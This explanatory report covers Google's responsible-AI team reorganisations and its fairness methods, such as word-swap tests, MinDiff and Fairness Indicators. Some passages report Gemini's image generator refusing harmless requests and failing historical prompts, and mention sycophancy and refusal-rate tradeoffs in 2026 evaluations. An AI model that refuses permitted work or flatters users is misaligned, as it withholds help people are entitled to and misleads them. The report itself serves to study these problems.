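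Three months later, Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that he wanted the Responsible AI teams to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", and he promised more investment in testing at Trust and Safety. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported as background that Google had recently paused Gemini's image generation of people after the model produced historically inaccurate pictures, some replacing white people with people of other races. A central team that first sees a model like this shortly before launch has little time to find the cause or change how the developers train the model.

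The 2026 move came after Kavukcuoglu took over at Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis announced the takeover to staff in August in two messages, under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Jeff Dean, whom Croak had reported to in 2021, was leaving to start a company. Pichai wanted the laboratory to "move fast and with clear purpose". Neither message mentioned the responsibility team.

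Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal email, that about 90 people would move to global affairs. They tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the reorganisation to early September. It's unclear how many of the 90 had moved from Google Research in 2024.

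Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some of them objected because they feared they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so fail to ask the right research questions. They also expected to lose independence and become worse at detecting threats. Some asked to join research groups that were staying at Google DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" was strengthening their ability to "inform safety".

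### Closeness or independence?

When Pichai explained the 2024 move and when staff objected in 2026, they made almost the same argument, that people who work on AI risks should be near the people who build the models. They can then learn about a new capability while it is still in development, and the developers can explain results that would puzzle an outsider. In its 2026 statement, Google used the word "closer" again, but about bringing responsibility teams closer to each other. That may help specialists share methods and avoid duplicate tests, but it doesn't replace access to the developers.

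The team's members expected a transfer from the laboratory to global affairs to make them less independent, and their fear is reasonable. Global affairs doesn't have to ship Gemini, but it has to defend Google before governments, and a legislator could cite a finding about a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users. The team would then report to a manager with a lobbying position to protect, and would lose some of its access to the developers. The usual argument for separation is that testers inside the laboratory work under the executive who has to ship the model, so moving them out should make them more independent. The pressure to ship was real in 2026, when Nolan (2026) described the state of Google DeepMind in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

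Working apart from product teams hasn't protected critics inside Google in the past. Gebru and Mitchell worked in research and owned no product. The Responsible Innovation team was already part of the compliance office when its reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready, and Google launched it anyway. Moving responsibility teams closer to product development guarantees little either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card nearly a year after the Responsible AI teams had joined the lab that built it.

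A team's place in the company therefore matters less than what it is allowed to do. It needs access to models during training, the right to publish unwelcome findings, and a way to take an objection to someone who is responsible for neither the launch nor the lobbying. The 2026 move most obviously puts its access to models at risk. The damage will be smaller if Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has to see the team's results before it approves a Gemini release.

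## What does it mean to make fairness a product requirement?

At Google, making fairness a requirement mainly meant expecting every team to consider it. A requirement can also be a measured target, such as a maximum difference in error rates between two groups of users, or a condition a product must meet before launch. Doshi's statements best support the first meaning. Google's documents also hint at targets for some products and describe at least one model that Google held back partly because of bias, but they don't show a fairness test that every product had to pass.

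### Expectation, target or launch condition

In the DataEthics4All transcript, Doshi says the AI Principles state what Google expects to see when a product goes to launch. That expectation works only if teams have a reason to meet it. Doshi made a similar point in her interview on Google's blog, arguing that companies would make more progress if they rewarded product creators for thinking about a broader set of people. Croak told Jana that her organisation benchmarked how product teams adopted recommended practices. A team could do well on that benchmark by following every practice and still release a product that works badly for some users.

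There is less evidence of targets. In the walkthrough *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, Google engineers Misherghi and Greenspan (2020) wrote that a team with a real product would have to ensure that its metrics "meet launch standards", but they gave no numbers. The documentation of TensorFlow, Google's software for building machine-learning models, leaves the balance between fairness and performance to "the product owner". Each product therefore seems to have had its own standard. The closest thing to a company-wide number is the 80 or 85 percent that Gennai suggested as a compromise before Bard's launch.

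The evidence that Google made fairness a condition of launch is mixed. Doshi said that reviewers could block a project, and Google listed bias among its reasons for not releasing Imagen in 2022. But that same year Google wrote that teams "can" seek ProFair testing, so that testing was optional. Fairness has since become less prominent in Google's descriptions of its launch process. In its 2025 report, Google said that its launch requirements focused on safety, privacy and security, and mentioned bias only as something its design principles aim to minimise. Its 2026 report describes no test for unfair bias.

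### Unequal errors and offensive associations

A team that wants to test for fairness first has to know what kind of failure it is looking for. In the VoiceTube captions of her 2019 talk, Doshi distinguishes two kinds. A product has a "disproportionate performance" problem if it makes more errors for one group than for another. It causes "representational harm" if it produces an offensive stereotype or association, which can hurt people even if it happens rarely.

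Her example was Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit. A user found that it scored "I am straight" at 0.04 and "I am gay" at 0.86, where a higher score means readers are more likely to find a comment toxic. Google looked for similar cases by changing one word at a time. "I am Muslim", "I am Jewish" and "I am Christian" should all get the same score, so any difference points to an association with the word itself.

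To find unequal performance, Google needed many comments about each group and a human judgement of whether each comment was toxic. Google could then count the harmless comments that the classifier flagged and the toxic ones that it missed.

Neither test can replace the other. A classifier that scored all three religious sentences at 0.9 would pass the word-swapping test while wrongly flagging many harmless comments. The test for equal error rates averages over thousands of comments, so one insulting result would hardly change its outcome.

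Doshi also described possible fixes. Engineers can replace every identity term with a neutral tag so that the model can't treat groups differently, but then it also can't recognise when a term is used as an insult. Google mostly added data instead. It collected positive comments about identity from around the world, including one from a pride parade, and generated short harmless sentences. By its sixth version, the classifier's errors were much more even across groups. Doshi acknowledged that this result came from short artificial sentences and that real comments were harder. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason.

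### An invented example

Suppose a classifier scores comments by members of two groups, A and B, and flags those that score above a threshold. The test data contain 1,000 harmless comments from group A, 4,000 harmless comments from group B, and 1,000 toxic comments from both groups combined. These numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Group A: harmless comments flagged | Group B: harmless comments flagged | Gap | Ratio | Toxic comments missed |
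|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 (20%) | 400 (10%) | 10 points | 2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90 (9%) | 120 (3%) | 6 points | 3 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 40 (4%) | 40 (1%) | 3 points | 4 | 400 |

The percentages are the false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags more comments from group B than from group A, but a harmless comment from group A is three times as likely to be flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.7 halves the gap between the rates but makes their ratio worse, and the classifier misses 400 toxic comments instead of 150. This would be an improvement for a team with a target for the gap, but not for one with a target for the ratio. Google's researchers have used both measures.

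Fairness Indicators, the Google software that Doshi helped launch, shows such results as a bar for each group next to a baseline, such as the overall average. A developer can change the threshold and see how the bars move. Clicking on a bar opens the individual comments behind it in the What-If Tool, another program, where the developer can change a detail of a comment and see whether its score changes.

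The software also shows confidence intervals, which indicate how far a rate might be off by chance. With 1,000 harmless comments, group A's 9% has a margin of about two percentage points either way. With only 50, the margin would be about eight points, and the team couldn't be sure there was a gap. Xu and Doshi warned that even strong performance across all groups "does not necessarily prove that a system is fair".

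Giving each group its own threshold would require Google to know each commenter's group, and it usually doesn't. With thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the false positive rates would be 4% and 3%. But Prost and Beutel (2020) explained in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* that some users choose not to share such information or later delete it. Google therefore looked for ways to change the training, which requires only a small sample with known groups.

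### The 2019 case study

The case study Doshi co-wrote examined this problem in a real product. Beutel and colleagues worked on a classifier that predicted whether an item broke a product's policy, and Google acted against every item that scored above a threshold. They did not name the product or the two user groups they studied, and they left the actual error rates off their charts because the tests were sensitive. The original model wrongly flagged harmless items from Group 1 at 5.3 times the rate for everyone outside that group, and for Group 2 the ratio was 2.18.

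Some of this difference came from the items themselves. The researchers found that a sensitive group could have more harmless items close to the policy line, where human raters were also unsure. They therefore compared items with the same average human rating, a measure they called conditional equality. If they had compared items with the same use instead, the metric would have shown no problem even when a group still had a high error rate because it preferred a badly served use.

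Their choice makes the result depend on the raters. If raters are more suspicious of one group's harmless items, their prejudice will make those items count as difficult. Beutel and colleagues assumed that the ratings were unbiased and acknowledged that they couldn't easily check this.

They then replaced the original linear model with a small neural network, which cut the ratio for Group 1 from 2.62 to 1.44. (These figures start lower than 5.3, probably because they use the conditional measure, though the researchers don't explain the change.) Adversarial training cut the ratio further, to 1.04. Engineers using this method train an extra part of the network to guess a user's group from the model's internal signals, while training the main model to make that guess fail.

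The two parts work against each other, which makes training hard to control. Prost and Beutel later wrote that the method "too frequently caused models to degenerate during training" and made new product teams wary. Doshi gave the same reason in 2021 for moving on from it. In the case study, a simpler method did almost as well, and training was more stable. The researchers penalised the model during training for any correlation between its scores for harmless items and the user's group. The ratio for Group 1 was 1.05.

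For Group 2, the neural network reduced the ratio from 1.76 to 1.25, but it flagged more harmless items both from Group 2 and from everyone else. With a penalty for each group, the ratio fell to 1.11, still without lowering Group 2's false positive rate. A product manager who had asked only for a smaller ratio would have got one without making Group 2's users any better off, so a useful target also needs a limit on each group's error rate.

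### How MinDiff works

Google named this family of penalties MinDiff, because they minimise a difference between two groups. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced the correlation with a more sensitive measure. Training a model means adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that grows with its errors. MinDiff adds a second term:

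total loss = ordinary loss + λ × difference between the two groups' scores for harmless items

The number λ sets how much the difference counts. To calculate the difference, the researchers used maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The similarity of two scores is close to 1 if they are nearly equal and close to 0 if they are far apart. With the setting the researchers used, scores of 0.04 and 0.06 have a similarity of 0.96, while 0.04 and 0.86 have almost none. If both groups' scores have the same distribution, the terms cancel and there is no penalty. The correlation penalty mostly brought the two groups' averages and spreads closer together, so the distributions could still differ in other ways.

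Prost and colleagues compared the two versions on census data, where a model had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Without a penalty, the model was right 84.5% of the time, and the gap in false positive rates between men and women was 12 percentage points. The correlation penalty couldn't reduce the gap below two points, and at its strongest it cut accuracy to about 65%. MMD brought the gap below one point with accuracy still above 83%.

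In one of Google's production classifiers, a protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, with no loss in performance on the main task. This is a large improvement, but the method can't determine whether a ratio of 2.82 is low enough to launch.

Choosing λ is also a product decision, since a higher value brings the groups closer together but may reduce accuracy. In their walkthrough, Misherghi and Greenspan set it to 1.5 for a toxicity classifier that had wrongly flagged comments mentioning Jews or Muslims more often than comments mentioning Christians. The largest gap fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.6. They lowered the threshold from 0.45 to 0.40 to give both models a similar overall false positive rate, because otherwise the effect of a different threshold could have been mistaken for an effect of MinDiff.

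Doshi helped lead this research. When Google released MinDiff to outside developers in November 2020, it had already used the work to improve several of its own content classifiers. She said in 2021 that Google did not want to use it in some cases.

### Why the remedy depends on the product

MinDiff suits a classifier with a threshold and a known kind of error. Doshi's other examples needed different fixes, so they would need different requirements too.

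For the Nest Hub Max, a home display that recognises its users' faces, Google collected more training data. It then tested the model by skin tone, by perceived gender and by combinations of the two, because a model can do well on average for women and for people with dark skin but badly for women with dark skin. Error-rate targets make sense here, provided they cover both failing to recognise the owner and mistaking somebody else for the owner.

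More data doesn't help if it is all alike. People around the world drew shoes for Google's game *Quick, Draw!*, but most drew the same type, and the model failed to recognise other types.

Google's policy for Gmail's Smart Reply was to ban gendered suggestions. Doshi said Google wasn't comfortable guessing gender at all, because a person's gender may not be binary and common patterns are weak evidence about an individual. The rule is easy to check, since any "he" or "she" in a suggestion breaks it.

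Google Translate couldn't leave out gender, because some languages require it. It had learned from hundreds of millions of existing translations, and it turned a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Doshi said that even a perfectly precise model would lack the context to choose when the text doesn't specify gender, so Google offered both forms. A fairness requirement for Translate would have to cover the model and also whether the interface offers a choice in these cases.

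The Pixel camera's Real Tone project relied more on human judgement. Google asked photographers known for their pictures of people of colour to show where the camera failed, then improved face detection, white balance, exposure and the handling of blur. Developers can count undetected faces, but judging whether a portrait does justice to someone's skin is partly a matter of taste. Doshi told Analytics India Magazine that what counts as fair depends heavily on a product's context, and that teams should combine metrics with user research and testing.

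### Gemini's image generator

Generative models make a fairness requirement harder to write, because a request can have many good answers and the right one depends on context. Google ran into this problem in February 2024. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini's new image feature produced racially diverse groups when users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added non-white people to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also described Black Vikings and apparent refusals to show white people. Google stopped the feature from generating people about three weeks after launch.

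In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, for example when a user asked for someone walking a dog, but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any group. He didn't name the people who tuned the feature, so his post isn't evidence that Doshi was involved.

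If his explanation is right, Google had pursued a reasonable fairness goal without testing enough of the cases where it didn't apply. The first Imagen model had tended to show people with lighter skin. The new tuning would have scored well on a test that only counted skin tones in pictures of dog walkers, but Google also needed to test requests that named a group or a historical setting. Doshi had drawn a similar lesson from Translate in 2019, when she told developers that "context is key".

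Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature's return, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce an offensive picture. A launch condition that allowed no such pictures would therefore have kept the feature off permanently. Google would have to decide how many failures it could accept, and of what kind. According to Fortune, Google agreed in its 2023 White House commitment that its reports on new models should discuss effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias", but this didn't set a limit on failures.

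### Sycophancy, agents and refusals in 2026

Doshi told Fast Company Middle East that by May 2026 Google was evaluating models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and for agent safety, as well as for "traditional harms". An agent can carry out tasks for a user, so it might buy the wrong thing or message the wrong person. Google added guardrails and verification steps around the product for this reason.

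She also named the "blank response rate", or how often the model declines to answer, a measure with little relevance to a toxicity classifier. A model that refuses every sensitive question will rarely offend anyone, but it won't be very useful. She described a balance between declining to answer and going too far, which resembles choosing a threshold in the invented example, where reducing one kind of error increased another.

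Fairness is part of that choice, although Doshi didn't mention it in her answer. A model could have an acceptable blank response rate overall but refuse questions about one religion far more often than questions about another. Gemini's image generator seemed to have a similar problem in 2024. Google could check for such gaps by comparing refusal rates across groups, much as Fairness Indicators compares false positive rates.

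Google may already make fairness a product requirement. TWiT's *Google's Multi-Layered Approach to AI Safety*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of a podcast interview, reports Doshi's account that Google tests every new Gemini model for bias, among other unintended effects. The summary gives no metric or pass mark. Google writes on its *Building for everyone* page that no single technique ensures fairness in every situation and that its developers use a variety of approaches, especially for generative AI. This is consistent with what Doshi has argued since 2019, but a team that wants to launch a model still needs to know which result would block the launch.
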